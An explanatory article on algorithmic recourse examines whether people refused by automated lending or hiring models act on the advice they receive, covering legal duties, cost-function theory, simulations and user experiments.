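# Do people use algorithmic recourse when it is offered?

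## What recourse is and what counts as using it

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable automated decision by changing something about their situation and applying again. In the standard example, a model scores a loan application, the bank refuses it, and the applicant wants to know how to get a different answer next time. The same problem arises in hiring, bail and medical treatment. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) lists more than 50 technical papers on how to compute good advice for the person refused, which is a separate question from how many people take it.

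*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) gave the field its usual definition of recourse. It describes a hypothetical applicant whom a bank has turned down because of a model's score. She has five credit cards, $3,250 of debt, and no savings or retirement account.

A rejected applicant may be able to change something and reapply, which is recourse in the strict sense. In one hypothetical case, any one of three changes would flip the model's prediction: reducing her credit cards from five to three, paying her debt down to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account. A recommendation is a set of changes that a system tells a rejected person to make.

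She may also be able to appeal, which means asking the bank to review its decision while her situation stays the same. An appeal makes sense if the bank has wrongly recorded her debt as $32,500, or if the model ignored something a loan officer would consider. A request to correct wrong data also counts as an appeal here, since it doesn't require her to change her situation.

An opt-out is a request not to be subject to an automated process, or to a particular use of one's data. A loan applicant would normally have to opt out before the model runs, when she does not yet know that she will need to. Opting out gets her a different procedure, which may well lead to the same refusal.

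These options are poor substitutes for one another. An appeal will probably fail if the bank's data are right and its policy is firm, while paying off debt might work. If the data are wrong, paying off debt could waste her money. The options do share a default, which is that the model's refusal stands if the person does nothing.

One definition of recourse collected by Karimi and colleagues is broad enough to include appeals, because it covers reversing unfavourable decisions "by algorithms and bureaucracies". The narrower sense, which excludes appeals, works better for counting users, because the number of people who send in an appeal form is a poor guide to how many can pay off $2,250.

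### Counterfactual explanations and reason codes

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to be favourable. For this applicant, it might read, "If your debt had been $1,000 instead of $3,250, we would have approved the loan."

Reason codes are a short ranked list of the factors that counted most against an applicant, with no target values. American lenders have used them for decades. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, publishes a model refusal notice with a checklist of them in *Appendix C to Part 1002*. One entry is "Excessive obligations in relation to income". An applicant who receives this reason learns that her debts mattered, but not how much to pay off or whether paying it off would be enough. This is lawful because, under the CFPB's official interpretation of the rules, a lender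 need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone.

A counterfactual explanation is more precise, but it does not always tell people what they can do. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, compare telling a refused loan applicant that she needed less debt with telling her that she needed to be younger. Both explanations could be true of the model, but she can reduce only her debt. The explanation about age might still give her grounds for an appeal. Other features, such as a credit score, can change, but applicants cannot set them directly.

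The reverse problem gets less attention. Suppose the bank refused her mainly because of her age but sends only the advice about debt. The advice may work, but it misleads her about why she was refused. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien warn that recourse can mask bias in this way. A person who receives only a recommendation may never learn that she had a reason to appeal.

Karimi and colleagues distinguish the profile that would have won the loan from the actions that would produce that profile. Actions can have side effects. For example, closing two credit cards to improve the profile also lowers the applicant's total credit limit, which may hurt the application if the model counts the share of the limit in use. Good advice therefore requires some knowledge of how the features affect one another, which a counterfactual explanation does not need.

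### From offer to result

Between a refusal and a reversal lie several steps, and a person can drop out at each.

1. **Being offered the option.** The bank has to tell the applicant something beyond the refusal. It may make her ask first: a sample letter in CFPB's *Regulation B Sample Form* (2022) contains no reasons, only an invitation to request them within 60 days, after which the lender has 30 days to reply.
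2. **Noticing it.** She has to open the letter and see the relevant passage.
3. **Understanding it.** She has to know what to change and by how much.
4. **Starting.** She makes a first payment towards the debt.
5. **Finishing.** She gets the debt down to $1,000 and reapplies.
6. **Succeeding.** The bank approves the new application. Ustun and colleagues define recourse relative to a fixed model, so the advice holds only for as long as the bank keeps that model. If it has switched models or raised its threshold in the meantime, she can do everything asked of her and still get a refusal.

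The share of people who complete every step is the product of the shares who get through each one, so moderate losses at each step produce a large loss overall. The numbers below are invented, and the understanding step includes noticing.

| Stage (invented example) | Share of the previous stage | People left | The 36 approvals as a share of this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | – | 1,000 | 3.6% |
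| Offered recourse | 60% | 600 | 6% |
| Understand the offer | 50% | 300 | 12% |
| Start | 30% | 90 | 40% |
| Finish | 50% | 45 | 80% |
| Approved | 80% | 36 | 100% |

In the example, 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36, so 964 of the 1,000 people end up without a loan, even though the rate at each step is not extremely low. Most people are offered recourse, half of those who start finish, and four in five of those who finish get the loan.

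Few people would get a loan even if one step worked perfectly. If every rejected person received an offer and the other shares stayed the same, 60 people would get a loan. If everyone who understood the offer started, the number would be 120, the most that fixing any one step could achieve. Even 120 is probably too high, since people who start only after a push may be less able to finish.

Multiplying the shares is valid only if each one applies to the people who completed the previous step. Multiplying a comprehension rate from paid volunteers in an experiment by a completion rate from clients who sought out a debt counsellor does not give the rate for any real group of people.

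### The choice of denominator

Uptake is the share of people who use an option, out of those who could. Researchers can choose whom to count as able to use it and what to count as use. The 36 applicants in the example who got a loan are 3.6% of everyone rejected, 6% of everyone offered recourse and 40% of everyone who started. A bank could therefore truthfully advertise a success rate about eleven times higher than the one a critic could truthfully cite for the same 36 people.

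"Use" can be defined just as loosely. In the example, uptake among those offered recourse is 15% if use means starting an option and 7.5% if it means finishing one. The completion rate, the share of people starting an option who finish it, is 50% whether 90 people start or nine.

The overturn rate, the share of appeals that change the original decision, can mislead in the same way. Suppose, in another invented case, that a lender refuses 1,000 people, ten appeal and eight win. The overturn rate is 80%, but the appeals process has changed only 0.8% of the refusals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the overturn rate is not a reliable estimate of the share of all refusals that were wrong. Some of the 990 people who did not appeal may also have been wrongly refused.

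The best denominator depends on the question. The share of people who succeed after starting a procedure is a fair test of whether it works for those who enter it. A test of whether recourse protects people from bad decisions has to count everyone who was rejected, including those who were never offered recourse.

### Technical and practical availability

An option is technically available if a route to a different result exists in the model, the law or the interface. It is practically available if a person in ordinary circumstances can find the route, understand it, afford it and finish it in time. Technical availability requires something to offer at the first step and a possible approval at the last, while practical availability depends on all the steps between them.

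A person may have no recourse because no change they can make would alter the model's decision. Ustun and colleagues show that a simple linear model, one that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, gives everyone recourse if it uses only features that people can change and does not give everyone the same answer. Including even one unchangeable feature can break this guarantee. For example, if a model approves only applicants who meet every item on a list of yes-or-no criteria, anyone who fails an item they cannot change cannot be approved. Such a model may still be the most accurate one possible for the data. A stricter approval threshold can also remove recourse that people had before.

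A route to approval can also exist but be useless. Ustun and colleagues point out that a model formally provides recourse if it would approve someone whose income rose from $50,000 to $1 million. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. The applicant with $3,250 of debt has to pay off $2,250. If she can spare $50 a month, that takes 45 months, ignoring interest, which is too long to wait for the car or course she wanted the loan for. Someone with $2,250 in a current account could follow the same recommendation that afternoon.

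Sullivan and Verreault-Julien base their account of recourse on the capability approach, the economist Amartya Sen's theory of well-being, which separates the real freedom to do something from a merely formal possibility. People with the same resources can differ in what they are able to achieve with them, for instance because of illness or discrimination. On their account, a person who cannot achieve what a recommendation demands does not have recourse. This is stricter than the definition in the technical literature, where recourse exists if some permitted change would flip the prediction. Researchers try to narrow the gap between the two definitions with formulas that estimate how hard each change is.

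The capability approach also implies that low uptake does not by itself prove that an option was practically unavailable. A person can have the real freedom to cycle and never do so. Similarly, an applicant may understand the advice and be able to afford to follow it, but decide to borrow from a cousin instead. Distinguishing an obstacle from a choice requires evidence about where people dropped out and why.

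### Legal duties that create the offers

Laws are behind many of these offers, but the main ones require reasons, human review or an opt-out. They don't require a lender to tell a rejected applicant what to change and by how much. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. If a credit score played a part, a second statute requires the notice to include the score and up to four key factors behind it, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). On 12 May 2025, the CFPB revoked its guidance on refusals based on complex algorithms, according to its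 *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists a companion circular on checklist reasons among the withdrawals. The duty to disclose reasons survived, and a copy of the regulation that the website CustomsMobile checked on 24 August 2026 still contains the refusal forms. Two non-profit organisations sued on 29 October 2026 over the removal or narrowing of three of Regulation B's other protections, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

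In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When a company is allowed to make such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. This is a right to appeal, in the sense used above. The European Commission proposed new wording for the article in November 2025, so its exact terms may have changed.

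California's privacy agency, the CPPA, gives businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions in its *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). A business that uses automated technology for a significant decision must notify people beforehand. It must also let them opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision or falls under a narrower exception for some hiring, admission and work-allocation systems. Both the opt-out and the appeal must be easy and take minimal steps, which makes this one of the few laws that directly regulate whether recourse is available in practice. But the rules cover only systems that replace human judgement or come close to it. The law firm Wyrick Robbins, in *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-Making Technology Regulations*, also reads them as excluding lending decisions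 based on data that federal financial privacy law already covers, so the applicant with five credit cards might have no opt-out in California. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that a Colorado law taking effect on the same day will require banks to show customers the data behind an AI-based loan refusal and let them correct errors. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the right to correct does not extend to the score itself.

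## What recourse theory assumes about effort

Computer scientists who design recourse methods do try to work out what a rejected applicant should change and by how much. They treat this as an optimisation problem. Let x be the applicant's profile, a list of values such as her debt and her number of credit cards. Let h be the model, which turns any profile into an approval or a refusal. The method searches for another profile, x′, that solves this problem:

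minimise d(x, x′) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x) and x′ being feasible

Here d is the distance between the two profiles, so the solution is the nearest feasible profile that the model would approve. Feasibility excludes changes such as becoming younger. Some versions, including the one in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), also require x′ to be plausible, meaning that it resembles the profiles of real people.

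Recourse methods use a formula called a cost function to estimate how hard a set of changes is for a person. The simplest kind uses distance as a proxy for effort. Sparsity is the number of features that change, and proximity is how much they change.

For the applicant with five credit cards and $3,250 of debt, closing two cards or paying her debt down to $1,000 changes one feature, while opening a savings account and a retirement account changes two. Measuring proximity requires a shared scale, because in raw units paying off $2,250 would count as over a thousand times farther than closing two cards. A common solution is to divide each change by the typical spread of that feature among applicants. The example below uses invented spreads of two cards and either $3,000 or $1,500 of debt, and counts opening an account as 1.

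| Change | Features changed | Distance if debts vary by $3,000 | Distance if debts vary by $1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close two cards | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pay off $2,250 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Open two accounts | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The method recommends paying off debt if other applicants' debts vary by $3,000, but closing two cards if they vary by $1,500, even though her own situation is the same in both cases. Opening the accounts ranks last both times, although it might take her an afternoon, while paying off the debt could take years.

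The theory assumes that a person will make the change with the smallest distance. Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Setting the Right Expectations* that the standard problem has people changing their features exactly as recommended. For this to hold, the formula must rank changes as the person would, which the experiments in the next section test, and she must think the easiest change is worth making. The optimisation problem has no term for the loan's value to her, so it always produces a "best" recommendation, even if nobody would follow it.

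### Learning what a change costs a particular person

Most attempts to improve the theory focus on how it ranks the changes a person could make. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) criticises cost functions that are the same for everyone and stay fixed after deployment. A lender that found people prefer changing jobs to further study, for example, could adjust its estimates.

*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) describes a refused borrower who is advised to cut her monthly spending, although the money goes on treatment for a recent illness. The bank could not infer this from her profile. The paper's method, PEAR, therefore uses her choices between plans to estimate how hard each change is for her. It starts with an average guess, shows her two to four complete plans and asks which one she prefers. It then updates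 its estimate and picks new plans that should be informative to compare. After up to ten questions, it recommends the plan it estimates will be easiest for her. The difficulty of a plan can depend on the order of its steps, since getting a degree may make it easier to get a better job.

After ten questions, PEAR had removed between 55% and 91% of the extra effort required by a plan based on average preferences, compared with the ideal plan for the individual. The result depended on the dataset, the number of plans per question and how consistently users answered. But the users were simulated, with randomly drawn preferences, and their true effort was calculated using the same mathematical form as in PEAR. De Toni and colleagues acknowledge that the field had no evaluation on real users. Such an evaluation would require a realistic situation in which people felt that a machine had treated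 them unfairly.

Another approach starts from the fact that few people could say how many times harder it is to earn more than to move house, but most could say which is harder. In *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020), experts compare features two at a time. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, propose that users compare whole recommendations instead. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each feature f a score β_f for how easy it is to change. The probability that someone finds f easier to change than g is:

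exp(β_f) / (exp(β_f) + exp(β_g))

The cost of changing a feature is then minus its score.

Rawal and Lakkaraju show why ranking features by how easy they are to change is not enough. A refused applicant aged 28 can either ask for $10,000 instead of $12,000 and wait until she is 31, or move to the suburbs and raise her income from $2,000 to $3,000. Suppose that borrowing less is the easiest change, followed by moving, earning more and waiting. If the values of exp(β) are 10, 3, 2 and 1, in that order, the smaller loan and the wait are the easier package with a probability of 55%. If the values are 10, 9, 8 and 1, the ranking is the same, but the probability falls to 32% and the method should recommend moving and earning more.

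Their tests used only simulated answers. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) applies the same model to study participants' choices. Even real participants' comparisons can't predict uptake, because adding the same amount to every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The answers show which change is easier, but not whether the person would make either. PEAR has the same gap because its questions don't include "none of these" as an answer.

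The method in *Follow the Herd* (2026) infers the effort a change takes from how people's situations usually change. Effort is proportional to minus the logarithm of the change's probability for someone in that position. Suppose 20% of similar people pay off a debt and 2% change jobs. Changing jobs would then count as about 2.4 times as much effort. An advantage of this method is that it uses behaviour. But people may rarely make a change because nobody has told them it would help, and the method would wrongly treat that change as hard.

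Accounting for people's limits can also leave nothing to recommend. Budde and colleagues distinguish preferences from hard constraints, which are features that a particular person cannot change. They tested both on a partly synthetic loan dataset in which only income, savings, loan amount and loan duration could in principle change. An exact search accepted only plausible profiles, while a faster method based on neural networks could accept less plausible ones. Validity is the share of people whose recommendation would flip the model's decision. Plausibility is the share whose new profile is at least as likely, given the data, as their old one.

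| Features each person can change | Exact search: validity | Faster method: validity | Faster method: plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 99.9% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 99.5% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

When each person could change only one feature, the exact search found no valid recommendation for 78% of them. The faster method still found one for most people, but it usually proposed an unusual profile. The average cost of the exact search's recommendations rose only from 0.057 to 0.077, because that average covers only valid recommendations. A lender that reported only this average would make its system look almost as good for constrained people as for everyone else.

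Preferences caused fewer problems than hard constraints. When simulated people ranked the four features without ruling any out, the exact search's validity stayed at 96%. For 39% to 49% of them, it still recommended changing the feature they least wanted to change, down from 61% when it ignored their rankings. Budde and colleagues drew the constraints and preferences at random, so the size of the problem in practice depends on how many features real applicants can change.

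### Whether finishing is worth it

*Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (Olckers and Walsh, 2026) adds the value of the loan, which was missing. In its model, a lender faces applicants who are either profitable or unprofitable. Each applicant knows which type she is, but the lender sees only a score, which it converts into a probability p that she is profitable. The lender can accept her, reject her, or offer recourse with a requirement r, such as an amount of debt to pay off.

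Acceptance is worth v to the applicant. Meeting the requirement costs her K(r) + ε. The predictable part, K(r), rises with the requirement and is at least as high for unprofitable applicants as for profitable ones. The unpredictable part, ε, covers chance differences in cost, perhaps an unexpected car repair, and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum, ε̄. She finishes if v is greater than K(r) + ε. Her probability of finishing is therefore:

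(v − K(r)) / ε̄

If this comes to less than 0 or more than 1, the probability is 0 or 1.

In an invented example, v is 10, ε̄ is 12, and K(r) is r for profitable applicants and 2r for unprofitable ones. With a requirement of 3, the probability is (10 − 3)/12, or 58%, for profitable applicants and (10 − 6)/12, or 33%, for unprofitable ones. The table shows the same example with two other requirements.

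| Requirement r | Profitable applicants who finish | Unprofitable applicants who finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 58% | 33% |
| 5 | 42% | 0% |

Making the requirement harder puts off both profitable and unprofitable applicants, but it puts off the unprofitable ones faster. It also makes the applicants who finish more valuable to the lender, for instance because they have less debt. A lender may therefore benefit from a requirement that many people fail to meet, and a low completion rate can be a sign that the scheme is working as the lender intended.

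Olckers and Walsh show that, under certain conditions, the lender offers recourse only to applicants in a middle band of scores. So many low-scoring applicants are unprofitable that even those who complete the recourse would lose the lender money on average. Most high-scoring applicants are profitable, and the lender would lose more from good customers giving up than it would gain from filtering out bad ones.

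In their worked example, the lender gains 1 from a profitable applicant and loses 1.5 on an unprofitable one. Without recourse, the lender accepts everyone whose p is at least 0.6. With recourse, it rejects applicants below 0.362, offers recourse to those between 0.362 and 0.661, and accepts everyone above that. The recourse band therefore includes people between 0.6 and 0.661 whom the lender would otherwise have accepted at once.

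An example with 100 applicants whose p is 0.65 shows why. If the lender accepts them all, it gains 65 and loses 52.5, for a profit of 12.5. If it offers recourse on the terms that suit it best, about 18 of the 65 profitable applicants and 8 of the 35 unprofitable ones complete the requirements. The lender's profit, including the extra value of the completed requirements, is then about 14.5. The lender is slightly better off, but 74 people lose a loan they would have had, and the other 26 have to work for theirs. At the bottom of the band, recourse helps applicants, because about 18 of every 100 people whom the lender would have rejected get a loan.

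A count of successful users would include both the 26 and the 18, although recourse harmed one group and helped the other. Telling the groups apart would require knowing what the lender would have done without the scheme.

Making the requirement more useful to the lender does not reliably help applicants either. In the same example, the lender then asks less of people with a p of 0.60 but more of people with a p of 0.65.

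The middle band disappears if the lender can set a requirement that no unprofitable applicant would meet, like the requirement of 5 in the invented table, or one valuable enough to cover its loss on such an applicant. The lender would then never reject anyone outright. The model leaves out competition from other lenders, who might accept people in the upper part of the band at once. Olckers and Walsh leave open whether this would protect those people. The model also doesn't allow for people who overlook the offer or misjudge the effort, so real completion rates could be lower than the formula gives.

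### Advice that stops working

In Olckers and Walsh's model, anyone who completes the recommended changes is sure of approval. In reality, recourse takes time, and the requirements may change before a person meets them. Fonseca and colleagues simulate this for a resource with a fixed number of places. They start with 100 applicants. In each of 50 rounds, the ten with the highest scores get a place and leave, between eight and twelve newcomers arrive, and everyone else receives advice on how to reach the lowest score that earned a place. They define reliability as the share of people who get a place among those who acted on the advice and reached the recommended score.

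In the simplest version, each rejected person has the same chance of acting, and everyone who acts reaches the target exactly. Reliability declined over time at every setting. It fell close to zero when about half or more of the rejected people acted and at least nine newcomers arrived per round. Much of this is due to the limited number of places. If half of the 90 people rejected in the first round reach the target, 45 people compete for ten places, so at most 22% of them can succeed.

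In more realistic versions, where people could fall short of the target or exceed it, the results were more erratic. The threshold sometimes dropped because there were fewer newcomers than places. The advice was then reliable, but people who followed it had done more than they needed to.

*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) proposes predicting how far the threshold will rise and telling people to aim higher. On real and synthetic datasets, a larger share of initially rejected people won a place this way than with advice based on the old threshold. Setting a separate target for each person could increase that share further, but would require more effort.

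When places are limited, low uptake helps keep the advice accurate, and a campaign that raised uptake could make the advice fail. This doesn't apply to a lender that approves everyone above a fixed standard.

Advice can also expire when the lender updates its model. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, find that retraining on newer data, corrected data or data from another place can invalidate recommendations. They also prove that recommendations requiring less effort are at greater risk of this. The easiest change takes a person only just across the threshold, where a small shift in the model can undo it. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) therefore proposes a method, ROAR, that looks for recommendations that would survive a range of changes to the model.

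That protection requires more effort from the applicant. If the applicant with $3,250 of debt had to reach $700 instead of $1,000 to be safe, she would need another six months at $50 a month. In the invented example for Olckers and Walsh's model, raising the requirement from 3 to 4 reduces completion from 58% to 50% for profitable applicants and from 33% to 17% for unprofitable ones. Safer advice is more likely to work for those who finish, but fewer people will finish, so the total number of successes could rise or fall.

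Applicants can sometimes go to another lender, but those lenders may have limits too. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi, 2025) simulates 200 rejected people and 15 providers with different models. Each person has an easiest route to approval, but some providers run out of places, so some people have to take a harder route elsewhere. The paper measures welfare with a score that falls as recourse gets harder. Even with 200 places in total and the best possible matching, welfare on a credit dataset was only 84% of what it would have been with unlimited places. On a criminal-justice dataset, it was 83%.

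Moving places to the providers whose requirements were easiest to meet eliminated the loss. The simulation assumes that a central planner matches people with providers and that everyone follows the advice. Real applicants would have to find the right lender themselves, so they would probably do worse.

### Unequal effort between groups

These delays do not affect everyone equally. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (Bell, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) extends the simulation to two groups. It begins with 1,000 people and runs for 20 rounds, each with 100 places and 100 newcomers. The groups have equally strong top performers, but the other members of the disadvantaged group start with lower scores on average. Both groups win places at similar rates, so selection looks fair by a common test.

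The table gives the results for the largest starting gap, three standard deviations. "Effort" is the total improvement a person makes before succeeding.

| Expected improvement per round | Disadvantaged group's effort per success, relative to the other group | Extra rounds it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.64 times | 1.57 |
| Advantaged group improves twice as fast | 1.43 times | 2.53 |
| Disadvantaged group improves twice as fast | 1.61 times | −0.17 |

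When the disadvantaged group improved twice as fast, it succeeded at about the same time as the other group. With no starting gap, the same extra effort would have put it 1.34 rounds ahead. People who start further back also face new competitors and a moving threshold for more rounds.

Choosing the top scorers separately within each group nearly eliminated the delay when both groups improved equally fast, cutting it from 1.57 rounds to 0.04. The effort ratio fell from 1.64 to 1.21. Another remedy adjusts the model so that rejected people in both groups are equally far from approval. In one experiment, this gradually reversed the threshold until people improved their chances of approval by making their profiles worse.

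In Bell and colleagues' simulation, people leave only when they succeed. If repeated failure makes real people give up, the disadvantaged group would probably lose more of its members, and the gap in success would be wider than in the simulation.

Groups may also differ in what they can change. Budde and colleagues assigned race at random to simulated loan applicants, so it was unrelated to their finances. They let each applicant change two features. White applicants were much more likely to be able to change their income and savings, while other applicants were much more likely to be able to change the loan's amount and duration. The cost and plausibility of recourse then differed by race, and non-white women were worst off. An audit that assumed everyone could change all four features would have missed the racial gap. Budde and colleagues designed these profiles to show that a hidden gap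 is possible, so they are not evidence of its size in any real population.

### Willingness to act as an input

None of these studies observes anyone deciding whether to follow a recommendation. Each one contains a rule for who acts.

| Study | Who acts, by assumption |
|---|---|
| Jabbari | Everyone who receives a recommendation |
| Khotanlou and colleagues | Everyone whom the planner matches with a provider |
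| Fonseca and colleagues | A share set in advance or, in one version, mainly people close to the target |
| Bell and colleagues | Mainly people close to the target, with improvements drawn from a distribution chosen for each group |
| Olckers and Walsh | Everyone for whom acceptance is worth more than the effort |

The rules are reasonable guesses, but they determine much of the result. Fonseca and colleagues' advice can be fairly reliable or almost worthless depending on how many people act. The simulation can show that if half of the rejected people reach the target, most of them will be disappointed, but it can't establish whether that many would try.

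These models also assume that everyone who receives a recommendation notices and understands it. Even if they accurately predicted which people who understand it would start and finish the changes, they would overestimate uptake among all recipients.

Fonseca and colleagues argue that banks and colleges could easily measure what the simulations lack, such as how many people reapply and how much they have improved. Bell and colleagues knew of no public dataset with such records. Researchers instead use general datasets on income, credit and criminal justice that were not designed for studying recourse. Bell and colleagues also wrote that the standard example, recourse after a refused loan, did not seem to exist outside the literature. Path to Apple Card, a scheme for some people rejected for Apple's credit card, comes close.

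## Experiments with simulated rejections

Researchers have studied how people respond to recourse mostly by simulating rejections. Participants imagine applying for a loan, or act for an imaginary applicant, and receive a refusal with advice. The researchers then record their ratings, choices or plans. These experiments can show which kinds of advice people find believable, easy or useful, but they do not measure whether people act on it, since nobody could get a real loan by doing so.

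User tests of counterfactual explanations are fairly rare. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports that a 2021 survey by Keane and colleagues covered over 100 methods for generating these explanations and found user tests for only 21% of them.

### Small changes and large ones

Recourse theory assumes that people will accept and follow the recommendation with the smallest distance. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this on 362 Japanese workers. They chose people who planned to buy a car, had no loans and earned less than 10 million yen a year, so that the scenario resembled a decision the participants might really face.

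Each participant imagined asking for a two-year car loan worth a third of their annual income. They entered 16 real facts about themselves, including their education, job title, working hours and use of LinkedIn, and then waited two weeks for an answer.

Every participant received a refusal, because the fictional lender had a secret rule against any loan above a quarter of the applicant's income. The refusal came with five recommendations, each a profile presented as one that would have won approval. The researchers took these profiles from a pool of about 3,700 real people, choosing people whose incomes were a third higher than the participant's. One profile differed from the participant's in as few features as possible, and another had the smallest total distance from it. The researchers drew the other three at random to get a wide spread of distances.

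Participants answered two questions about each recommendation on a scale from 1 ("strongly no") to 7 ("strongly yes"): whether it was a reasonable explanation for the refusal, and whether they would carry it out to get the loan.

Distance had no detectable effect on whether people accepted the explanation. The average rating was about 3.3, a little below the neutral point of 4, whether the recommendation changed one feature or a dozen. Distance did affect willingness to act, which was highest for the smallest changes, fell as the changes grew, and then levelled off. Average willingness was about 2.6, between "no" and "slightly no".

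The participants' comments help to explain why the two results differ. Many people who were offered a tiny change didn't believe that such a small difference could be the reason for the refusal. According to the system, one participant would have been approved if they had worked from home for two to four hours a day instead of up to two. The participant wrote "Almost same" and gave the explanation the lowest possible rating. Another, who needed a university degree instead of a junior-college qualification, asked, "That's it?" A degree takes years, but it counted as a small change because it moved one feature up by one level.

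Some participants found a long list of differences more convincing. One whose recommended profile belonged to a company president wrote, "The career is too different," and gave the explanation a 7. Another accepted a list of ten changes and explained, "Because I realize how much I'm not enough."

However, people liked the small changes as tasks. A participant who needed to work slightly longer hours said they would "do it in a heartbeat". Another, who needed more years with the same employer, wrote, "All I have to do is wait a little." People who received long lists of changes complained about the time, the money and the number of items. One wrote, "I don't want to change various things just to apply for a loan." This person was weighing the effort against the value of the loan, which the standard optimisation problem leaves out.

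The participants who doubted the tiny changes were right to do so, because the fictional lender's secret rule considered only income. The researchers had left income out of the profiles so that the recommendations would not all be to earn more. Working from home for two extra hours would have made no difference. Because none of the explanations gave the real reason, the experiment provides little evidence about how distance affects belief in a correct explanation.

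The result for willingness is stronger because the survey told participants that a person with the recommended profile would get the loan. But each participant rated five recommendations in a row, and a recommendation with one change may look more attractive next to one with eleven changes than it would alone in a letter.

Tominaga and colleagues conclude that researchers need to rethink their distance formulas, but the evidence for this is mixed. A method that minimises distance would rarely recommend eleven changes if one would do, and the theory did best when one or two changes were enough. The problem arises for people who have no small change available. For them, the method selects the nearest of several distant profiles, although the experiment suggests that they would be about equally unwilling to pursue any of those profiles. Tominaga and colleagues suggest setting a firm upper limit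 on distance. A lender that did this would have nothing to recommend to some applicants, but it would avoid sending advice that few people would follow.

The ratings also varied between respondents, even after the analysis accounted for distance. This supports the case for personalised costs, although the experiment did not show why some people were more willing than others.

Participants marked only 72 of the 1,810 recommendations as containing a change that was impossible for them, and the researchers excluded those. Even the recommendation to become a company president stayed in the analysis. Participants had to answer "yes" if a change was impossible, so some may have ticked the wrong box. If so, the analysis includes advice that people could not have followed, which would lower the average willingness to act.

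### Exact advice that misses something

A recommendation can be correct about the model and still be wrong for the person, because the model uses only the information in the application. Upadhyay and colleagues ran three experiments on this problem, in which participants played career counsellors helping college students who had failed to get a paid internship.

Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills. The participant saw these ratings, a note presented as feedback from the hiring manager, and a timetable of courses over three semesters. Each course added one star to a skill, and the participant could choose up to four courses. A simple linear model, which participants never saw, then determined whether the student got the internship.

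In the first experiment, the note contained either a counterfactual explanation, which showed one set of star ratings that would have got the student hired, or reason codes, which ranked the three most important skills.

The participant had to get the student hired in as few semesters as possible. The participant read in the instructions that the students were struggling to pay rent and might have to drop out if they lost their homes. The hiring model had no information about this. No plan could succeed in one semester. The participant earned a bonus of 5 cents for a plan that succeeded in two semesters, 1 cent for one that succeeded in three, and nothing for one that failed.

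In half of the tasks, participants could finish in two semesters by following the advice. In the other half, the timetable clashed with the advice. Suppose the counterfactual explanation recommends two more stars in algebra and one in calculus, but algebra runs only in the second and third semesters. Following the advice then takes all three semesters, although a different mix of courses could get the student hired in two. In the real tasks, seven combinations of courses would have got the student hired, but only one of them fitted into two semesters when the timetable clashed with the advice.

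The researchers analysed the results of 100 people. Participants' plans succeeded 78.5% of the time with counterfactual explanations and 77.2% of the time with reason codes, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants failed in more than a fifth of the tasks with counterfactual explanations, although copying the explanation exactly would have worked every time and taken only a few clicks.

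When the timetable clashed with the advice, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with counterfactual explanations and 2.47 with reason codes. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so roughly 10% of successful plans took two semesters with counterfactual explanations, compared with roughly 53% with reason codes. These figures exclude failed plans. If the overall success rates also held in the clashing tasks, about 8% of all plans made with counterfactual explanations succeeded in two semesters, compared with about 41% of those made with reason codes.

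The bonus gave participants a reason to look for the fast route. Copying the advice earned a guaranteed 1 cent and a fast plan earned 5 cents if it worked, so trying one was worthwhile if it had more than a one-in-five chance of success. Most people copied the advice anyway. Their comments suggest that a specific target made them focus on getting the student hired rather than on the deadline. With reason codes, more people mentioned time ("Time here was more important than the elective," wrote one) and were willing to replace the top skill with the next one on the list.

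Even so, 74% of participants preferred the counterfactual explanations. They liked the exact numbers, which they said made it easier to choose courses. Some of the 26% who preferred reason codes found the counterfactual explanations misleading because they showed only one route to success. A lender that chose its letters by customer preference would have picked the format that led to slower plans in this experiment.

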